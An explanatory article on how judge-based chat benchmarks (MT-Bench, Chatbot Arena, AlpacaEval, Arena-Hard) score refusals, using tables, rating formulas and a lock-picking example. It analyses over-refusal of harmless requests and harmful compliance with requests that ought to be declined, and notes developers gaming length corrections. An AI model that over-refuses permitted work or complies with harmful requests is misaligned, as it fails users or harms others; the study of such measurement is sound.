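# How judge-based chat benchmarks score refusals and harmful compliance

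## What are judge-based chat benchmarks, and what counts as a refusal?

A judge-based chat benchmark ranks chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, by how a judge rates their answers. The judge may be a person, usually a member of the public who votes on a website, or another language model, which researchers call an LLM judge. The judge reads a request and the answers to it, then picks the better answer or grades each one. Developers turned to this method because most chatbot requests, such as one for a travel blog post, have no answer key, so a script can't mark the answers as it would a multiple-choice exam.

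MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are four judge-based benchmarks that often appear in research on chat models. They were designed to measure which answers people like, not whether a model should have answered at all. But when a model refuses, the judge faces that second question too.

### The four benchmarks

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presented both benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 questions written by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Every question has a second turn. For example, the model first writes a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. An LLM judge can compare two models' answers or grade each answer alone. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) grades each of a model's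 160 responses alone, from 1 to 10.

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions. A visitor types whatever they like, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It opened in April 2023 and had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024 (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*).

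AlpacaEval consists of 805 single instructions that resemble what people asked Alpaca, an early research chatbot, on its public demo. The model under test and a fixed baseline model both answer each instruction, and an LLM judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge.

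Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena and replaces the human voters with a judge model. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, had GPT-4 Turbo check 200,000 Arena prompts for seven qualities, including specificity and the need for domain knowledge. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and drew 500 from the rest. The judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the order swapped, because LLM judges tend to favour the first answer.

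| Benchmark | Start | Judge | Source of prompts | Number of prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2023 | LLM | Researchers, by hand | 80, with two turns each | Average grade, 1 to 10 |
| Chatbot Arena (now Arena) | April 2023 | Public voters | The voters themselves, live | No fixed set | Bradley–Terry rating |
| AlpacaEval | 2023 | LLM | Instructions typical of the Alpaca demo | 805 | Win rate against a baseline, raw or length-controlled |
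| Arena-Hard | April 2024 | LLM | Hard prompts from Chatbot Arena | 500 (version 2.0: 500 new ones plus 250 for creative writing) | Win rate against a baseline |

### Why developers report these scores

The benchmarks matter most to people who publish open recipes for post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. These developers may train dozens of variants and need to evaluate each one quickly. Li and colleagues put the cost of one evaluation at $20 for Arena-Hard and $10 for MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, whereas live human voting is far too slow and expensive to repeat for every variant. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, compares different mixes of training prompts on nine benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2. Removing the safety prompts lowered the AlpacaEval score from 45.4 to 35.4, which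 might surprise anyone who expects safety training to lower scores. However, removing the instruction-following prompts lowered it about as much, to 34.8.

Judge-based benchmarks are also attractive because their rankings agree with those of human voters. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. Looking only at 20 top models, Li and colleagues found 0.92 for the same pair, 0.93 for Arena-Hard and 0.90 for MT-Bench. The lower figures are probably the better guide for comparing strong models, since a mix of very good and very bad models is easy to rank.

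Authors often treat the scores as evidence of more than popularity. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) note in *Style Outweighs Substance* that many post-training papers report only or mainly these benchmarks, and that their abstracts claim better reasoning, more accurate responses and less harm. A benchmark can support the claim of less harm only if it scores harmful answers and refusals sensibly. Tatsu Lab warns in its *AlpacaEval* documentation that the benchmark does not measure the risks a model could cause.

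All four benchmarks were still in use in 2026, though some were doing better than others. Chatbot Arena is thriving under a new name. It moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024, according to *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) by LMSYS, the research collective that started it. It became "Arena" on 28 January 2026, according to *Arena (AI platform)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Much of the research on refusals predates the name change and uses the old name.

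AlpacaEval's official leaderboard, by contrast, has not been updated since 27 December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a March paper on a training method, uses AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and the first version of Arena-Hard. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), a July paper, also uses AlpacaEval 2.0. Arena-Hard's second version needs GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*. *JudgeArena* (2026), an August paper on software for running such benchmarks, covers both versions of Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. In English, every open model in its case study did worst on Arena-Hard's second version.

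Researchers can run the same benchmark with different judges. The *JudgeArena* case study used Google's open model Gemma 4 throughout. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* ran the original AlpacaEval with GPT-4o-mini as judge and a much older OpenAI model as baseline. Two papers can therefore both report AlpacaEval scores that aren't comparable, and if judges treat refusals differently, that difference directly affects the scores.

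### Win rates and ratings

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a given model, but benchmarks handle ties differently. AlpacaEval has no ties. Its judge outputs a probability between 0 and 1 for each instruction, and the win rate is the average over all 805 instructions, times 100. A model compared with itself scores 50%. Each instruction contributes up to about 0.12 percentage points, so a model level with the baseline drops by about 0.06 points if it refuses one instruction and loses that comparison outright. Arena has many ties and excludes them from its plot of head-to-head results, so those win rates cover only comparisons with a winner.

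Arena's ranking needs one more step, because no two models face the same opponents or the same prompts. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons, gives each chat model a single coefficient, written ξ, and turns the difference between two coefficients into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

Equal coefficients give 50%. The site's software looks for the set of coefficients whose predicted probabilities fit the recorded votes best. Chiang and colleagues had earlier published Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, and switched because Bradley–Terry coefficients are better for statistical estimation. The published numbers still look like chess ratings, since Arena multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000. On the chess scale, with powers of 10 in place of powers of *e*, the formula reads:

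$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

On the November 2026 leaderboard, Google's top-ranked Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,527 and the much cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 1,436. With a 91-point lead, Gemini should win about 63% of their battles, ignoring ties (1/(1 + 10^(−91/400)) ≈ 0.63). Against the runner-up, which is only 7 points behind, it should win about 51%. When scores are that close, small differences in behavior can matter, including how often a model refuses.

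Judges also favor long answers. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's raw AlpacaEval win rate was 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for detailed ones. Their correction fits a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero. This narrowed the model's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Refusals tend to be short, so the regression could in principle attribute some of their lost score to length, and the correction would then restore it. Dubois and colleagues saw a similar loophole, in which a developer deliberately cuts off the answers that a model does badly on, and they added a mild penalty on the length term to close it.

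### Kinds of response

A refusal is a response that declines the task without attempting it, even if it explains why or offers something else. Several other model behaviors look like refusals but don't meet this definition.

| Response | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | Carries out a harmless request | Asked how to get red wine out of a tablecloth, it gives the steps |
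| Disclaimer | Attempts the task and attaches a caveat | Asked how to treat a mild sunburn, it gives the usual advice and adds that it is not a doctor |
| Partial compliance | Gives general or safe information but withholds the harmful detail | Asked how to open a neighbour's padlock, it explains how padlocks work and leaves out how to defeat one |
| Ethical refusal | Declines and cites harm, law, morality or propriety | Asked for ten café reviews by invented customers, it declines because they would deceive readers |
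| Technical refusal | Declines and cites its own limits | Asked for the weather in Oslo right now, it replies that it has no live data |
| Harmful compliance | Carries out a request that it ought to have declined | Asked for the same ten café reviews, it writes them |

Researchers define refusal differently. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses "refusal" only for responses that decline in order to follow safety and ethical standards. This excludes technical refusals, where the model lacks the information to answer, such as the weather in Oslo. A wider definition that includes both kinds is more practical for chat benchmarks, because judges see both and may dislike both, though perhaps not equally. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier on hand-labelled responses to separate ethical refusals from technical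 ones in Chatbot Arena data. Without that step, a study of how voters react to moderation would partly measure how they react to a model that lacks information.

The hardest distinction is between partial compliance and an ethical refusal that offers an alternative. A response that attempts any of the task is not a refusal. For the padlock question, general facts about padlocks count as part of an answer, but a response that only offers to draft a polite note to the neighbour is a refusal. Two careful annotators could still disagree about a particular case, so any count of refusals is somewhat uncertain.

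### Right and wrong refusals

Nothing in the text of a refusal shows whether it was right. "I can't help with that" is a good reply to someone who wants invented reviews and a useless one to someone with a stained tablecloth. With clear-cut requests there are four cases:

| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | Right: a normal answer | Wrong: an over-refusal |
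| **Harmful request** | Wrong: harmful compliance | Right: a justified refusal |

A judge who always prefers the fuller answer gets only the top row right, while one who always rewards caution gets only the bottom row right. To score both rows correctly, the people who run a benchmark need information about the request. They can label the prompts in advance, which is feasible for a fixed set of 500 or 805 prompts, or tell the judge to consider whether the request deserved an answer. Neither is easy on a site where the public types the prompts. The closest substitute there is an automatic moderation classifier, which marks some prompts as unsafe afterward.

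Suppose two equally good models are compared on 100 prompts, five of them harmful. Model A answers everything, while Model B refuses the five harmful prompts and answers the rest. Each wins half of the 95 harmless prompts, and there are no ties. A's win rate is 52.5% if the judge always prefers an answer to a refusal, and 47.5% if it always prefers the refusal on the harmful prompts. The ranking flips even though the models' responses are the same. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.5% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 17 points, the gap between second and seventh place on Arena's November leaderboard. With fewer harmful prompts, the effect shrinks in proportion.

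The four cases work only if people agree which row a request belongs in. Reasonable people disagree about whether a model should comply with a borderline request, such as one for a crude joke about a religion, so a vote against a refusal may reflect a considered opinion about the request. Technical refusals don't fit the grid well either. Asking for the weather in Oslo is harmless, so the table counts a refusal as wrong, but a model without live data would have to make up an answer. In the experiment behind *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, so a correct technical refusal can still lose the vote to a made-up answer.

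## What do the judging instructions say about refusals and harm?

The judging instructions for all four benchmarks don't mention refusals or harmful requests. They either list qualities to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy and detail, or give no criteria at all. Each judge therefore has to decide how much credit to give a refusal.

A made-up request shows what this means in practice. A user writes, "I'm locked out. How can I open the lock on my own front door without a key?" Three models respond:

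- The first refuses. It says that it can't help anyone get past a lock and suggests calling a locksmith.
- The second complies partially. It explains how a pin lock works and suggests trying the back door or the landlord, but leaves out how to pick the lock.
- The third gives a full answer, with step-by-step instructions for picking the lock with improvised tools.

Most people would probably call this request harmless, since people get locked out. But a burglar could make the same request, and neither the model nor the judge can check whether the door belongs to the user.

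| Instruction | Criteria it names | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, pairwise | Following instructions, helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail | A, B or tie |
| MT-Bench, single answer | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail | A grade from 1 to 10 |
| MT-Bench, maths and reasoning | Correctness and helpfulness | A, B or tie, or a grade |
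| AlpacaEval 2 | Quality and relevance, from a human perspective | One of the two models |
| Arena-Hard | Correctness, helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity where needed, missing information | Five steps, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better" |
| Chatbot Arena | None | A, B, "tie" or "both are bad" |

### MT-Bench

In the pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the LLM judge to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. They list six factors to consider, including helpfulness and level of detail, and ask for a short explanation before the verdict. They also warn the judge not to favor an answer because of its position, its length or the assistant's name.

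On these criteria, the full answer to the lock request has a clear advantage because it does what the user asked, in more depth and detail than the other two responses. The refusal still has some merit, since it contains no errors and its locksmith tip is relevant. The partial compliance falls somewhere in between. A judge could penalize the full answer as dangerous only by extending "helpfulness" to people other than the user, which the prompt neither suggests nor forbids.

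The warning about length does little to protect a short refusal, because level of detail is one of the judging criteria. Judges also don't always follow the warning. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own list items, which added no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

The single-answer prompt lists the same six factors but doesn't describe what a 1, a 5 or a 10 looks like. One judge might give the lock refusal a 2 because it doesn't answer the question, and another might give it a 7 because it is accurate and points to someone who can help. MT-Bench averages 160 grades, so a five-point difference on one response moves the score by only 0.03. But a refusal in the first turn can also hurt the second answer, because if the follow-up asks for the instructions as a checklist,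 the model has nothing to rewrite.

Human raters received almost the same instructions as the judge model. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to judge MT-Bench answers, and added only a request to use the tie button sparingly. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the site displayed GPT-4's reasoning and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Showing raters the reasoning is a good way to catch careless votes, but it could also have let GPT-4's view of refusals influence the human votes if the questions had produced many refusals.

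An MT-Bench judge can consider ethics when the user's request includes it. In one question, the user asks for headlines about bio-energy that handle the ethical dilemmas with care. Zheng and colleagues reproduce a judgment in which GPT-4 marked down a set of headlines for ignoring those dilemmas. GPT-4 treated ethics as part of the task, which is different from asking whether a model should do the task at all.

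### AlpacaEval

The judge prompt in Tatsu Lab's AlpacaEval repository is much less detailed. For AlpacaEval 2, the judge model has to pick the output that is best from a human perspective, based on quality and relevance, and return only the name of the model that produced it.

So the AlpacaEval judge is predicting what people would like. For the lock request, that depends on which people. Someone locked out of their home wants the full answer, whereas a neighbour who has just been burgled might prefer the refusal. The phrase "a human perspective" doesn't specify whose, so a judge model will rely on whatever it learned in training about people's preferences.

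An AlpacaEval judge gives only a number, so researchers also can't tell why it rejected a refusal. It could have found the refusal unhelpful, too short or too preachy. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard judges write out their reasons, which researchers can check for any mention of harm, although the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard has the most detailed prompt. Li and colleagues have the judge write its own answer to the request before it compares the two responses. The judge then looks for mistakes, assesses whether each response is helpful, relevant and concise, and notes any important missing information.

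When the judge model writes its own answer first, its policy on refusals affects the comparison. If it explains lock picking, its answer will contain a set of steps, none of which appear in the refusal. If it refuses, the full answer will seem to be the one that doesn't match. Two judge models could therefore follow the same prompt faithfully and reach opposite verdicts.

However, the judge's answer may not be very independent, because its prompt already contains both responses. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve maths problems before grading them, in many cases it repeated a mistake from the answers it was grading. GPT-4 accepted incorrect answers in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, 6 of 20 when it solved the problem first, and 3 of 20 when it received a reference answer that it had written separately. Similarly, a judge that would normally refuse the lock request might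 write out the steps after seeing another model do so, though this is speculative because the experiment didn't involve refusals.

Arena-Hard is also the only one of the four benchmarks whose instructions explicitly credit a response for holding back. If a request is ambiguous, the judge should consider a clarifying question more helpful than an answer based on assumptions. Chiang and colleagues included this rule in a forerunner of the Arena-Hard prompt. A model that replies "Is this your own home, and what kind of lock is it?" could therefore do well before explaining anything.

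This rule probably doesn't help refusals much. A refusal doesn't ask for information, and the user has already said that the door is their own. The rule also seems to be about what the user wants, whereas the worry with a borderline request is often what the user will do with the answer. Few Arena-Hard prompts should be ambiguous anyway, since Li and colleagues selected them partly for specificity, which they defined as asking for a well-defined output without ambiguity.

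On the five-point scale, strong preferences count for more than slight ones. In the forerunner, Chiang and colleagues counted a significant loss as three losses and a slight loss as one. They compared each model with a baseline on 350 prompts, twice per prompt. Suppose a model refuses one prompt and ties with the baseline on all the others. If ties count as half a win, its win rate falls by about 0.14 percentage points if the refusal loses slightly both times, and by about 0.43 points if it loses significantly both times. Li and colleagues also penalize large losses more heavily. The lock refusal can therefore lower a model's score more if the judge rates it a complete failure than if the judge rates it a minor annoyance.

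### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's voters get hardly any instructions. A screenshot from early 2024 in the paper by Chiang and colleagues shows only two rules besides voting for the better model. Visitors may keep chatting until they identify a winner, and their vote won't count if a model's identity is revealed during the conversation. As of 2026, Arena's *FAQ* explains how votes turn into ratings but contains no advice on what makes an answer better.

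Chiang and colleagues deliberately left out criteria because they thought it would be difficult to get so many people to apply one grading rubric consistently. They asked only for a comparison. For the lock request, a voter may reward the full answer because it solves the problem or the refusal because it seems responsible, and the rules allow either vote. Unlike an LLM judge, the voter wrote the prompt and knows whether the house is theirs, but a burglar's vote counts as much as a homeowner's.

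Visitors can also argue with a refusal before they vote. If the first model refuses, the voter can reply that they have the deeds to the house and see whether it then helps. The vote then reflects the whole exchange. The rule on identity may also remove some refusals from the ranking. Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that contained the names of models or companies, so this filter would discard the vote on a refusal that begins "As an AI developed by OpenAI".

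The "tie" and "both are bad" buttons matter most when both models refuse. Voters can press "tie" if they think both were right to refuse, or "both are bad" if they find both responses useless. Pressing "tie" is the closest they can come to marking a refusal as acceptable without preferring it to anything. Later analysis can easily lose this distinction, as when Zheng and colleagues combined the two votes into a single "tie" label to train a small judge model on Arena data.

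Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined how voters used these buttons. LMSYS added "both are bad" on 29 April 2023, a few days after the first votes in the public log. From May 2023 to August 2024, 17.0% of votes were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. Chen and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model. Each voter perceives the two answers as having qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$ and has a minimum standard $r$. The voter presses "both are bad" if

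$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

and otherwise prefers the better answer. In the lock example, suppose one model refuses and the other complies partially. A relaxed voter picks the partial answer. A demanding voter who wanted instructions rejects both, and the model that refused escapes a defeat.

That standard rose over time. Among pairs of models that hadn't changed, Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Refusals don't seem to explain the increase, because it was still 1.59 points a month after they controlled for refusals, answer length and features of the prompt. In 2024, the stronger model's win rate in decisive comparisons stayed flat. Anyone using "both are bad" votes to measure how people feel about refusals should therefore compare votes from the same period.

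### How judges fill the gap

LLM judges get the values missing from their instructions mostly from training. Zheng and colleagues chose strong chat models as judges partly because developers often train them on human feedback, which should bring their preferences close to people's. That training usually covers refusals too, so a judge model already has a policy on lock picking even if the prompt doesn't include one. A benchmark's maker can change that policy by switching to a different judge, even if the instructions stay the same.

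Li and colleagues ran Arena-Hard with four judge models and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The rank correlation was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo, but only 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and about 0.7 with Llama 3 70B. The experiment doesn't isolate refusals, and these differences could have many causes, such as skill at checking code. Still, they suggest that rankings depend a lot on the judge even when the prompt is detailed.

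More explicit criteria might make judges more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judge models compare pairs of answers in both orders. On difficult pairs, where both answers came from the same model, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave inconsistent preferences nearly a quarter of the time. Feng and colleagues attribute this to judges applying different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. When judges first wrote a rubric for the question, this kind of inconsistency fell by 16.1%.

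However, a judge can be consistently wrong about refusals. A judge that writes its own rubric for the lock request may give top priority to either "gives working instructions" or "avoids enabling burglary", and then apply that rubric faithfully. Any one judge's verdict on a lock refusal is likely to be stable, because a refusal and a full answer are so different. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and in 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were closer in quality. It is less certain whether a given judge will prefer the refusal or the answer. Later sections cover how often refusals win under human and LLM judges.

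### What the makers say about safety

Most of the benchmarks' makers acknowledge that safety is missing. Zheng and colleagues write in their limitations section that their paper "emphasizes helpfulness but largely neglects safety", even though they consider honesty and harmlessness crucial for a chat assistant. They expected similar methods could measure both with a modified default prompt. Researchers have since tried judge prompts that mention safety, but the standard MT-Bench prompts don't mention it.

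Chiang and colleagues also write that their Chatbot Arena study concentrates on helpfulness and overlooks safety, and they see a need for "a parallel mechanism" to evaluate safety. That mechanism would leave the vote unchanged and report safety separately, whereas the modified prompt proposed for MT-Bench would make harmlessness part of the verdict. Tatsu Lab warns that AlpacaEval doesn't measure the risks a model could cause, which also implies that developers should look elsewhere for a safety score.

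Li and colleagues are the exception. Their limitations section covers a possible bias toward technical prompts and the lack of multi-turn and non-English conversations, but not safety. Perhaps they saw no need to discuss it, because Arena-Hard's prompts are mostly technical problems and they had removed offensive content. But the omission makes it easier for a developer to treat an Arena-Hard score as an overall assessment of the model.

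### Length control and style control

Two statistical corrections affect refusals without mentioning them: AlpacaEval's length control and Chatbot Arena's style control, which covers formatting as well as length.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains style control, which extends the Bradley–Terry regression behind the ratings. Besides a coefficient for each model, the regression gets coefficients for four differences between the answers: length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The predicted probability that answer A wins becomes

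$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + z \cdot \gamma)}}$$

where ξ is a model's strength, z holds the four style differences and γ holds their estimated effects. LMSYS measures each difference relative to the total for both answers and then normalizes it. A 40-token refusal against a 400-token answer has a length difference of (40 − 400)/(40 + 400) ≈ −0.82 before normalizing. Length turned out to be by far the strongest factor, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text.

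Suppose the lock refusal and the full answer come from equally strong models, and the refusal is two normalized units shorter. Ignoring formatting and ties, the regression predicts that the refusal will win about 38% of the time (1/(1 + e^(2 × 0.249)) ≈ 0.38) instead of 50%. A loss therefore lowers the refusing model's rating less than it would without adjusting for length, and a win raises it more. If voters choose such refusals far less than 38% of the time, the adjustment removes only part of the penalty for refusing.

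If the first model had instead refused with a lecture on burglary, longer than the full answer and formatted with headings and bullet points, the regression would predict an advantage from the extra length and formatting, so a loss would count more heavily against the model. Style control therefore tends to help models that refuse briefly and penalize those that refuse at length.

This doesn't adjust for refusals directly. LMSYS mentions common refusal words as a possible style feature but didn't include them among the four. Without such a feature, the regression treats a 40-token refusal the same as a 40-token correct answer. If voters dislike refusals for reasons other than brevity, the length coefficient may absorb some of that dislike and boost every model that writes short answers. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational and that other factors may be correlated with length.

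AlpacaEval's length control treats short refusals slightly differently from Chatbot Arena's formula. It divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and applies the tanh function, which levels off for large differences. At two standard deviations, the value is 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. When the baseline's answer is very long, a one-line refusal and a short paragraph therefore get almost the same correction, whereas Chatbot Arena's formula still gives them different ones.

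Li and colleagues also adopted style control for Arena-Hard and tested whether a developer could get around it. When they told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, its score without style control rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, below the ordinary version's 41.7. Padding a refusal with extra explanation is therefore unlikely to raise its score when style control is applied.

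On Chatbot Arena, the correction moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th overall and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus to 14th, and controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th. Refusals could have contributed to either shift because they are usually short and unformatted, but so could ordinary answers written in plain paragraphs. The shifts therefore don't establish that Claude was regaining votes it had lost by refusing.

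## How many harmful or borderline requests do the benchmarks contain?

MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use fixed prompt sets, probably contain very few harmful or borderline requests. Their published descriptions explain how the prompts were chosen but don't include a count of such requests. In Chatbot Arena's data up to January 2024, a moderation classifier flagged 3% of requests.

| Benchmark | How the prompts were chosen | Stated step against unsafe prompts | Makers' figure for unsafe prompts |
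|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Researchers wrote them for eight categories | None | None |
| AlpacaEval | Researchers combined five public test sets | None, but one of the five is explicitly a "helpful" set | None |
| Arena-Hard, first version | A language model picked demanding prompts from Chatbot Arena | Removal of offensive content | None |
| Chatbot Arena | Voters type whatever they like | Automatic flagging | 3% of requests flagged |

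The number of harmful or borderline requests matters because the way a judge scores refusals affects a model's score only when the model refuses something. A later section shows how much so few prompts can change a score.

### MT-Bench

None of MT-Bench's eight categories is about safety. Zheng and colleagues chose them to cover common uses of a chatbot: writing, roleplay, extracting information from a text, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. They also wanted questions hard enough to tell good models from bad ones.

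In one maths question, the model has to evaluate a cubic function at a point and then find where the function equals zero. In another, it has to explain how government policy affects inflation and unemployment, then explain it again as if to a five-year-old. A model could easily get these wrong, but it has no ethical reason to refuse them.

The researchers wrote every MT-Bench question themselves, so the set could contain a harmful request only if they had put one there. By contrast, a random sample of 80 Chatbot Arena requests would contain two or three flagged ones at the 3% rate. Any refusals on MT-Bench are therefore likely to be over-refusals or technical refusals. For example, a model that takes the prompt too literally might decline to write the blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii because it has never been there.

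### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions come from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project by some of the same researchers. The AlpacaFarm team wanted a test that resembled real use, and they had a record of what people had typed into Alpaca's public demo. They couldn't publish the record for privacy reasons, so they used it to guide how they combined five existing public test sets.

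| Source | Instructions | Share of the 805 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, a project that generated training instructions with a language model | 252 | 31% |
| Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot | 188 | 23% |
| Koala, a research chatbot from Berkeley | 156 | 19% |
| Anthropic's "helpful" test set | 129 | 16% |
| Vicuna, an early chatbot by the makers of MT-Bench | 80 | 10% |

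The Anthropic portion matters most here because Anthropic collected two kinds of conversation for its research on helpful and harmless assistants. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks. In the other, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke it into harmful responses. Dubois and colleagues list only the helpful test set as a source. If they had taken the 129 Anthropic instructions from the red-teaming data instead, about one in six AlpacaEval prompts would have been an attempt to elicit a harmful response.

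The 129 instructions may still not all be harmless. "Helpful" describes what Anthropic asked the crowdworkers to do, and some workers may have asked for help with something dubious. The other four sources could also contain a few such requests, since Dubois and colleagues don't mention screening any of them for harm.

The eight printed sample instructions include questions about the causes of the Great Depression, toys for imaginative play and how to get nicer handwriting. The closest to borderline is a request to turn Martin Luther King's most famous speech into a rap song, which a very cautious model might treat as disrespectful.

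Dubois and colleagues checked their mixture by comparing its model rankings with those from the private demo data, and the two agreed closely. This is good evidence that the public set can stand in for the demo data for comparing the quality of models' answers, but not that both contain the same share of harmful requests. People who try out a new chatbot often test its limits, while researchers who assemble a test set usually have no reason to include those attempts. My best guess is that the demo data contained more harmful requests, but I can't check because the data are private.

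### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard's prompts come from the public, so harmful requests could have got in. Li and colleagues narrowed down the original 200,000 prompts in several steps:

1. They removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and prompts in languages other than English.
2. They used software to sort the remaining prompts into about 4,000 topics.
3. They kept only prompts with at least six of the seven qualities. Besides specificity and domain knowledge, these are complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
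4. They discarded whole topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five qualities.
5. They picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

They also made sure that the final 500 prompts contained no personal information or offensive content. They don't say how they checked or how many prompts they removed.

The quality filter is selective. Li and colleagues had the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo grade 75,000 Arena prompts, and only 17.9% had six or more of the seven qualities. Casual requests rarely pass. "Yo, what up my brother" has none of the qualities, and a question about who was president in 1975 has four. One of the low-scoring topics is "Flirty Texting Strategies", where models might apply different standards of appropriateness.

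However, none of the seven qualities concerns harm. A detailed request for help with a sophisticated fraud could be specific, complex and technically demanding, and it would have a real-world application. The check for offensive content would have to catch it, but some harmful requests, such as a polite one for a convincing phishing email, contain nothing offensive.

The prompts are public, so anyone can look for exceptions. The file lists them alphabetically by topic, and the 92 consecutive prompts from the note-taking app Obsidian to Rubik's cubes are mostly about programming, with some about maths and business. One of the 92 is clearly borderline. The user notes that it is unsafe to pass passwords on a Linux command line, then asks which command an attacker could use to steal one. A system administrator could have a good reason to ask this, and the weakness is well known, but a cautious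 model might refuse. Another of the 92 asks for a fix to code that is vulnerable to attack.

This run includes all the topics that begin with "Python", so it is probably more technical than the rest of the file, and it would be unwise to extrapolate from it to all 500. At least one of its prompts could also cause technical refusals. It asks for a PowerPoint file with text and pictures, and a text-only model might decline or write code that creates the file.

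In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues changed the Arena-Hard judge's instructions so that it also compared answers on safety, style, correctness, completeness and conciseness. Most models got nearly identical safety scores. This is some indirect evidence that hardly any prompts gave them a chance to be unsafe, but the judge could also have been bad at noticing safety problems, and the experiment doesn't show which.

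The 250 creative writing prompts added in Arena-Hard's second version seem more likely than the other new prompts to include borderline requests, because fiction often involves violence, crime or sex. A request for a story about a poisoning can be harmless or a pretext for asking about poisons, and models differ in how readily they write such a story. Without a count of borderline requests, this is only a reason to check the creative writing prompts first.

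### Why prompts that separate models are rarely harmful

Benchmark makers want prompts that reveal differences between models. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench with this in mind. Li and colleagues measured this ability to tell models apart as "separability", the percentage of model pairs whose scores have confidence intervals that don't overlap.

Prompts on some topics separate strong models from weaker ones much better than others. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several Arena topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on movie recommendations. A benchmark maker who wants a clear ranking should choose more prompts on topics like Python games.

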